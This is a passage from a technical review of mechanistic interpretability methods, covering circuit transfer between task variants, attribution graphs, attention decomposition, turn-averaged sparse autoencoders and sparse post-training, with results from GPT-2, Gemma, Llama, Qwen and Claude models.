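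| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. Entity binding accounts for about three-quarters of the pairs, so the total mostly reflects that task. But the rate was even lower for indirect-object identification, where only three of 21 pairs transferred in both directions, even though the prompts are short and rigid.

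Some of the drops were large. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for questions about the first entity in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The circuits changed gradually along the list, with an edge overlap of 0.60 to 0.76 between neighbouring positions and 0.41 between the first and eighth.

The three retrieval mechanisms that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found could explain part of this, since their balance shifts along a list. But in their results order matters most at both ends, which would make the first and last positions more alike than either is to the middle. The steady change in Qwen's circuits does not obviously fit that pattern.

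One-way transfer is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms, because one variant of a task may need everything the other needs plus an extra step. In Llama, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but the circuit for two numbers did not work for three. The model may therefore handle the third number by extending the two-number circuit rather than replacing it.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* also found differences within addition. It divided two-number problems in Gemma 2 2B into 64 groups by the number of digits in each number, then compared how the model's edges ranked in importance across groups. With a rank correlation cutoff of 0.6, the groups formed about five families, including one where both numbers had the same length and another where the first was much longer. With a cutoff of 0.4, they formed a single family, so the number of mechanisms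 depends on the chosen cutoff.

In this case, the model's accuracy supports the split. Gemma got 70% of addition problems right when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one, but 47% when the two-digit number came first. If the model used one general method for addition, its accuracy should not depend so much on the order of the numbers.

### Indirect-object circuits for individual prompts

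*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt to avoid averaging across prompts. The method starts at the output and finds the signals that make each attention head attend to a particular token. It removes the strongest signals until the attention falls below a threshold, then repeats the process for the components that wrote those signals. It requires no counterfactual prompt.

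They applied it to 3,000 indirect-object prompts, with 100 for each combination of 15 sentence templates and two name orders, and kept those that the model answered correctly. None of the three models had a single circuit for the task, but the circuits did form groups:

- In GPT-2 small, they divided clearly by name order, depending on whether the right answer was the first or second name in the sentence.
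- In Pythia-160M, which is about the same size, they divided mainly by sentence template.
- In Gemma 2 2B, neither division was clear, and the circuits seemed to depend on finer details.

The groups were clearest when the researchers compared both the edges and the signals passing along them. Head 9 in layer 9, one of GPT-2 small's main name movers, appears in the circuits for both name orders but receives very different signals in each.

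In one prompt, Jack and Kelly go to a garden and Jack gives a basketball to someone. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the researchers label "second item in parallel pair". An S-inhibition head writes a matching signal at the final "to", and the name mover head then attends to "Kelly" and copies it. When the correct name comes first in the pair, this signal cannot identify it, and the model relies on more general signals about parallel structure.

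A language model wrote these labels, so the explanation is partly a hypothesis. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals had a label that fitted their strongest examples significantly better than it fitted random text, compared with only 31% in Gemma 2 2B.

Circuits in separate groups may also still use the same method. In Pythia-160M, the researchers compared typical circuits for two templates, one about working at a place and the other about commuting to it. The circuits belonged to different groups, but most of their heads had close counterparts that carried similar signals.

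### Sorting the examples before the search

Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by how the model seems to solve them, then finding a circuit for each group. Their version works as follows:

1. Score every edge on each example with EAP-IG.
2. For each example, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs.
3. Compress these patterns to 20 numbers per example and use a standard clustering algorithm, k-means, to group similar ones.
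4. Run ordinary circuit discovery on each group.

The grouping worked well when the dataset contained different tasks. On a mixture of indirect-object and repeated-sequence prompts in GPT-2 small, it produced seven groups, each with prompts from only one task. Each group's circuit had high faithfulness on its own task and close to zero on almost all prompts from the other. Every circuit found from random groups of the same prompts worked about equally well on both tasks.

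Results within a single task were weaker. For the seven pairs of variants where each variant's circuit failed on the other variant, clustering separated the variants almost completely. The circuits specialised clearly in four of these pairs and weakly in one, but random groups also showed a boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random division.

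The researchers also told the algorithm how many groups to make in these tests, because its automatic estimate was too high. That number is unknown for a collection of stories. The grouping depends on accurate attribution scores, and somebody still has to work out what the examples in each group have in common.

Mixing is probably a bigger problem in varied semantic datasets than in short templates, although none of these studies tested this directly. Stories can differ in wording, in the order of their facts, and in whether they state a clue or only imply it, and any of these differences could lead a model to use a different method. But mixing also occurs in prompts that are neither long nor semantic, such as addition problems and sentences about Mary and John.

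### Different edges for the same computation

Two circuits can also have different edges without reflecting different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues used a copying task in which only the frequency of the words varied. They searched for a circuit three times in each of four frequency bands and three times in a mixed control set, with new words each time.

The circuit discovery method ACDC removes an edge whenever patching it changes the model's output by less than a set threshold. If two edges can do the same job, ACDC may remove either one, and a small difference between datasets can determine which one.

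In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for words from different frequency bands had an average edge overlap of only 0.37, but two searches on the same band gave an overlap of just 0.39. Most of the difference between bands therefore came from rerunning the search, so the low overlap is weak evidence of separate mechanisms for common and rare words.

The researchers then tested what the differing edges did. They started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. In Pythia-1.4b, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on words from their own condition and by 0.733 on words from the others. The ratio of the two gains is

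$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{0.733}{0.756} = 0.97 .$$

Across the five models, this ratio ranged from 0.81 to 0.97, so edges that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered about 99% of the circuits' performance. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results, with ratios from 0.94 to 0.99.

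Makou and colleagues also tested the effect of length by removing the ten unrelated words between the original sequence and its repetition, which shortens the prompt from 21 tokens to 11. In Pythia-160M, the circuit for the short prompts scored 82.7% on short prompts and 80.4% on long ones. The circuit for the long prompts scored 92.4% on long prompts and 88.9% on short ones. The two circuits had an overlap of only 0.54, but each scored almost as well at the other length, which suggests that the model used much the same mechanism for both. This is good evidence that extra length alone doesn't always require a new circuit, although the task has a simple rule and even the longer prompts are short.

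### How to distinguish the two cases

To check that the tests could detect separate mechanisms, Makou and colleagues built a case where they knew there were two. They trained small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cue tokens. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after the other, it had to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer.

Before searching for circuits, they ablated the attention heads in the last three layers, which damaged copying but not memory. Ablating the MLP blocks in those layers had the opposite effect. Six models passed this check, and the same circuit search then gave very different results from the copying experiment:

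| Measure | Common and rare words, Pythia-1.4b | Copying and memory, average of six small models |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap, same condition | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Edge overlap, different conditions | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Transfer efficiency | 0.97 | −0.06 |

Repeating the search on the same kind of prompt shows how much overlap to expect when the mechanism has not changed. Testing each circuit on the other kind of prompt then shows whether the structural differences matter. By this standard, the seven pairs in Rai and colleagues' study that failed in both directions are the strongest candidates for separate mechanisms. The circuits for the groups that Franco and colleagues found still need to be tested on the other groups' prompts.

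Transfer in one direction is harder to interpret. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits for common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for common words. Rai and colleagues gave all their circuits the same number of edges, so size cannot explain their one-way results. A harder variant may still need additional edges, though.

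A transfer test should also keep only the edges that the search selected. When Makou and colleagues instead kept every outgoing edge from each selected component, the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. Keeping these extra edges can hide differences between circuits by restoring connections that neither circuit includes.

Even successful transfer can be misleading. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* tested the original indirect-object circuit on prompts where Mary's name occurs two or three times. The circuit preferred the right answer more strongly than GPT-2 small did:

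| Times Mary's name occurs | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Plain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The high scores come from the ablation. It keeps the information that the repetition-detecting heads receive from John's second mention, but replaces the corresponding information from Mary's second mention with averages. The circuit therefore always suppresses John, which happens to be correct. In the intact model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the two names.

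When the researchers searched again on the new prompts, they found the same heads and most of the same edges, with overlaps of 92% and 85%. The model may therefore reuse many of the same components and connections on these prompts, but the original circuit's high scores are not evidence of that. Comparing attention patterns revealed a problem that accuracy alone would not have shown.

A more direct test is an intervention that would produce different answers under different mechanisms, as in the lookback experiments. For example, the reflexive mechanism that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe uses a pointer to the answer word. If researchers patch this pointer into a prompt that does not contain the word, retrieval fails, whereas a signal that encodes "the third group" would still retrieve an answer from the new prompt. This test requires a hypothesis about each mechanism, which is much easier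 to form for a list of boxes than for a varied set of stories.

### What a small circuit proves

A small, faithful circuit may not be the only one, even for a fixed set of prompts. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for different subgraphs that could each perform indirect-object identification in GPT-2. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. They set all edges outside the subgraph being tested to zero, which is a stricter test than replacing them with averages or values from another prompt.

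Two of the subgraphs, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both produced the right name on every test prompt. They shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Removing either subgraph from the model lowered accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Each subgraph therefore passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

The researchers also found a subgraph with three edges. After removing any one of those edges, they could still find another subgraph that performed well. They conclude that a discovered circuit is one valid way to produce the behaviour, not "the" mechanism. They also argue mathematically that such alternatives should be common in large networks, where many features overlap in the same activations.

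This does not establish that GPT-2 normally uses all these subgraphs. The search optimises for edges that give the right answer when everything else is set to zero, so it may find routes that contribute little in the intact model. The accuracy measure also requires only that the right name score higher than the wrong one, not that the subgraph reproduce the size of the model's preference. But the same doubt applies to other small circuits that researchers find by optimising a score. Their size shows that a few connections can be enough, but it doesn't rule out other ways the model could do the task.

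Li and Subramani examined two further properties of circuits. A circuit is consistent if the same components matter across examples of a task, and specific if removing it damages that task more than removing another task's circuit does. Their tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect-object identification, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easier and harder science questions.

For each example $i$, they took the top-scoring 10% of components as its circuit $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ contained every component that appeared in at least half of these. They measured consistency as

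$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. If an example's circuit has 100 components and 80 belong to the task's circuit, its reuse is 80%. For specificity, they took the drop in a task's accuracy after ablating its own circuit and subtracted the average drop after ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
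|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks are consistent but barely specific to their task. Ablating another task's circuit hurts performance on a task nearly as much as ablating its own, partly because the circuits share many large, general-purpose components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Addition was a partial exception, because ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

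Neuron circuits are much more specific, except for indirect-object identification, where ablating the neuron circuit had no effect on accuracy. But they are less consistent, and a typical example's circuit shares only about 4% of its neurons with the task's circuit. In Gemma 2 2B, learned features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

The low reuse of neurons seems to conflict with the agreement results, where a small fixed set of neurons worked on new sentences. The reason may be that the addition and science prompts vary more. Every agreement prompt in those studies requires the same kind of choice between a singular and a plural verb, whereas addition problems involve different numbers and science questions different facts. Different neurons could matter for each problem or question even if the model follows the same steps.

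If so, neuron circuits for stories may also overlap little between examples, while circuits of heads and MLP blocks may mostly contain components that the model uses for everything. Li and Subramani's tasks don't test this, because none of them requires a model to combine the events of a story or follow several steps through a passage.

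## Tracing features through long prompts

Researchers can avoid averaging over examples by explaining one prompt at a time. An attribution graph does this using features instead of attention heads and MLP blocks. Researchers used such graphs to find the "Texas" step between Dallas and Austin in Claude Haiku. On a long prompt, however, the graph becomes enormous. The usual kind of graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to one earlier word rather than another, which may be the most important part of a task that spans several sentences.

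### Two meanings of size

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. A circuit made of these components has at most 156 nodes, however long the prompt is, unless researchers count each component separately at every token. A graph of features grows with the prompt, because each token activates its own set of features and each active feature becomes a node. Suppose that 100 features are active at every token:

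| Prompt length | Heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small | Active features | Pairs of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 156 | 1,000 | About 500,000 |
| 1,000 tokens | 156 | 100,000 | About 5 billion |

There are fewer edges than pairs, because a feature can affect only later layers and never earlier tokens.

The figure of 100 is invented but realistic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 88 active features per token for the largest feature set trained on an 18-layer research model, and 235 for the largest trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper's graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts.

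A graph can grow without the mechanism becoming more complicated. At 100 features per token, surrounding a passphrase with 1,000 tokens of unrelated text adds 100,000 nodes, but copying the passphrase may take no more steps than before. If the answer instead depends on five sentences of a story, more of the features matter, so the relevant part of the graph is probably larger.

### How an attribution graph works

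Ameisen and colleagues first train a cross-layer transcoder, a large set of features that together approximate the outputs of the model's MLP blocks. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. Training rewards accurate approximation and penalizes having many features active at once. The researchers then substitute the transcoder for the MLP blocks to create a replacement model.

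With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it was limited to tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

To explain a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer and token. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The output then matches the original model's exactly, and the direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ becomes a simple product:

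$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} .$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total strength of the paths from the source to the target that pass through no other feature. The target's input is the sum of its incoming edges. For example, a source with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 has an edge of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If another feature contributes 0.8 and the error correction contributes −0.3, the target's input is 1.5 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 2.0.

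In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" and pass through features that promote the right initial in the right place. Suppressing the features for one of these words also weakened the features for its initial.

Even a short prompt like this needs pruning, which keeps the nodes and edges with the most direct or indirect influence on the output. For another acronym, Ameisen and colleagues show the effect of different pruning thresholds:

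| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the graph's nodes comes from features and tokens that are still in the graph, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. Input from pruned nodes and error corrections lowers the score. A person can follow only a limited number of nodes, so if a longer prompt has more relevant features, a readable graph has to leave out more of them.

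The error corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace stops when it reaches one. In one attempted jailbreak, a user asked in scrambled text for malware, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. An explanation that runs through several sentences has more steps at which an error node could stop the trace.

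The graph describes the replacement model, so the influences it shows also need testing in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found that one feature's influence on another in the graph predicted the relative effect of ablating the first feature fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. When they changed activations in both models, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

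### What fixed attention leaves out

With the attention patterns fixed, the graph shows what each head copies but not why the head attends to the tokens it copies from. In the acronym example, the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect it matters mainly by changing the attention patterns, an effect the graph cannot show.

The gap is clearer when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has edges directly from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt".

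The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions. Asked when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, the model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases where the important computation happens in attention, and they chose case studies where this limitation mattered little. Their interventions also kept attention patterns fixed, so they could not detect features that matter by changing where an attention head attends.

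Stories about beliefs are probably among the difficult cases, because the graph could trace Carla's drink back to "coffee" but would not show the lookback that selected it.

Holding attention constant was still common in 2026. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues block gradients through queries and keys. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in an image generator, also treats attention as constant and leaves explaining it to future work as a separate, harder problem.

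### Explaining where the model looks

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in much of this gap. They break down the score that a head gives to the match between a query and a key. If the residual streams at the two tokens are sums of features, the score for head $h$ is a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score}_h = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\; u_i^\top W_{QK}^h\, v_j + \text{other terms}.$$

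The query token has features with activations $a_i$ and directions $u_i$, and the key token has features with activations $b_j$ and directions $v_j$. The matrix $W_{QK}^h$ combines the head's query and key weights, and the other terms come from biases and reconstruction errors. A large positive term means that its pair of features increases the head's attention to the key token.

With 100 active features at each token, there are 10,000 feature pairs for every head and every pair of tokens. Kamath and colleagues make this manageable by calculating how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph, then examining only the heads that carry the edges they want to explain.

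For this calculation, the researchers built a different kind of graph, with features trained on the residual stream at every layer and edges only between neighbouring layers. They left out edges between distant layers because information can pass between those layers through a chain of several heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. The drawback is that effects through the MLP blocks are no longer linear, so an edge may describe only what happens on that one prompt.

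For the Aunt Sally prompt, they found a two-step mechanism:

1. At the first "Sally", certain heads look for a title before a name and find "Aunt". They mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt.
2. At the second "Aunt", other heads look for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. They find "Sally" and copy it.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where these features entered the attention scores of selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect, perhaps because other heads compensate. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads.

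On the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attend to "correct answer" features, which are active around option B. Suppressing these features there and adding them at another option changed the model's preferred answer. But the researchers could not fully explain how the model produces these features. The graph suggests that the model combines features for 1945 with features for the end of the war, but error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens. The graph is therefore missing the link between the question and the option, which is the kind of connection that a long semantic task requires.

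In another example, attention heads compare meanings directly. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did. Instead, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A graph with fixed attention would miss this comparison, even though the prompt is only one sentence long.

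Explaining an attention score is not quite the same as explaining attention, because tokens compete for it. Suppose the right token has a score of 4 and every other token has a score of 2. With nine other tokens, the right one receives

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + 9e^2} \approx 45\%$$

of the attention. With 999 others, it receives 0.7%. The feature pairs behind its score of 4 are the same in both prompts, so a full explanation also has to say what keeps the other scores low. The method provides scores for every token, including negative contributions, but researchers still have to look through them by hand to find the important ones. That becomes harder as the prompt grows.

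Other recent work breaks attention down differently. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looks for small sets of directions where queries and keys match, including directions that bind related items. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits attention scores into interactions between parts of the model's weights, which researchers can view across a whole prompt. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) offers an interactive tool for investigating what individual heads do.

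### One set of features for each turn

Researchers can also shrink the graph by describing a whole stretch of text with one set of features. Der, Kamath and Thompson do this for conversations in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. They divide a conversation into turns, each of which is one message from the user or the model, and average the residual stream $x_t$ over all the tokens in a turn $T$:

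$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} x_t .$$

They then train a sparse autoencoder on these averages, and it learns to rebuild each averaged activation from a small number of features. Their version for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct has 32,768 features, of which an average of 128 are active in each turn. Averaging smooths out details that vary from token to token and keeps what many tokens share, such as the topic or the tone.

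The researchers compared these with ordinary per-token features and with a nested set. In the nested set, half of the features learn to rebuild the turn's average, and the full set learns to rebuild each token. An error of 0 is perfect, and always guessing zero would give an error of 1:

| Features | Error on turn averages | Error on individual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
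| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

Turn-averaged features reconstruct the average over a turn well, but they reconstruct individual tokens less accurately than predicting zero would. The nested feature set does nearly as well as the best specialised set on each measure.

The loss of detail also appeared when a language model was given descriptions of a turn's active features and had to pick the matching text from ten options. It was right 95.0% of the time with the strongest per-token features and 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged ones. However, when the model compared how completely two lists covered a turn's general characteristics, it preferred the turn-averaged list 87.9% of the time.

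Averaging over each turn makes the graph much smaller. For a 10-turn conversation of 250 tokens, a graph covering four layers would have about 5,000 turn-averaged nodes, compared with about 128,000 per-token nodes. Making each turn longer adds no turn-averaged nodes.

Der and colleagues applied the method to a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refuses a request, then gradually complies, and finally produces repetitive nonsense. Pruning reduced the graph from 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. The researchers then traced a path by hand from the nonsense back to a feature for repetitive text, then to one for jailbreak attempts, and then to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. When they aggregated per-token features over each turn instead, the path led to features for chemical names and JSON, a data format.

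The turn-averaged path makes more sense, but it comes from one conversation, and a path chosen for its meaning will tend to look meaningful. The researchers tested edges more systematically on 300 other conversations of two, four or six turns. For the 40 strongest edges in each graph, they pushed the residual stream in the source feature's direction at every token of that feature's turn, then measured the effect on the target feature.

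The effects almost always had the predicted sign. Their sizes also correlated with the edge weights, though less strongly for turn-averaged features than for the other two kinds. The correlations fell as conversations grew longer. Completeness rose with length, for reasons the researchers have not established. A graph of a longer conversation can therefore account for more of the computation even though its individual edges are less reliable.

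They also treated each of the 12 instruction paragraphs in a system prompt as its own turn, and tested eight questions that should each have drawn on one paragraph. With turn-averaged features, the relevant paragraph's share of the influence was always higher than it was for a neutral question, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. Per-token features gave similar results.

Averaging over a turn removes too much when the whole story is in a single message. In the bakery example, the closing time and Rosa's arrival would be part of the same average, so no edge could run from one to the other. Treating each sentence as a separate span would allow such an edge, since the method works with any division of the text, but it wouldn't show which words carried the information. Averaging also gives every token equal weight, even though Der and colleagues cite evidence that models store a summary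 of a sentence at its final full stop.

### Training the model to use fewer connections

Sparse post-training changes the model itself. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues add a gate to every attention head for each pair of tokens. The gate for token $i$ looking at token $j$ is

$$G_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)\big),$$

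where $q_i$ is the query, $k_j$ is the key, and $\sigma$ turns their match into a probability. If $G_{ij}$ is 1, the head uses its ordinary attention weight, and if it is 0, nothing passes between the two tokens. Ordinary attention weights can be tiny but never reach exactly zero. Training then reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction error close to its original level.

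After this training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo-7B used 0.44%. The prediction error rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo. In GPT-2's 64-token sequences, each attention head has 2,080 possible connections, so 0.22% is about five per head on average.

The circuits also became smaller. On a letter-sequence copying task, nine attention heads were enough to explain 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across the other tasks in the two models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. These tasks included indirect-object prompts of up to about 55 words, so the benefit extends beyond very short sentences.

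Sparse attention also makes it easier to explain why a head attends to particular tokens. Draye and colleagues needed 16.1 times fewer token pairs to account for 90% of a typical edge in GPT-2's attribution graphs, and the time to analyse a graph fell from hours to minutes. When the sparse model completed a prompt asking for the opposite of "large", five heads carried most of the effect from "large" to "small", compared with more than 40 in the original model. The researchers could trace the keys of these five heads to features for "opposite" and "large".

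These smaller circuits come from a modified model and only partly match the original model's circuits. On two tasks in GPT-2, the most important heads in the sparse and original versions overlapped by about 40–50%. Individual attention connections overlapped by only 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues expected this because their goal was to reorganise the computation into a simpler form.

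*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) instead limits how many MLP neurons can be active. The resulting circuits have a median of 12 neurons, but they are for single short prompts in a five-layer model.

The evidence for smaller circuits also comes from much shorter text than the retrieval tests in Llama 3.2 1B used. Draye and colleagues did not search for circuits in those tests, and they describe interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens as "an open challenge for the field".

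Ordinary practice still uses much shorter prompts. In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used attribution graphs from Gemma 2 2B to predict whether lines of generated code were correct. They skipped prompts of more than 550 characters and kept at most 8,192 feature nodes per graph, and they name the amount of computation required as the method's main limitation. In ordinary English, 550 characters is a little under 100 words, and the 34-word stories about Bob and Carla, together with their instructions, would have exceeded that limit.
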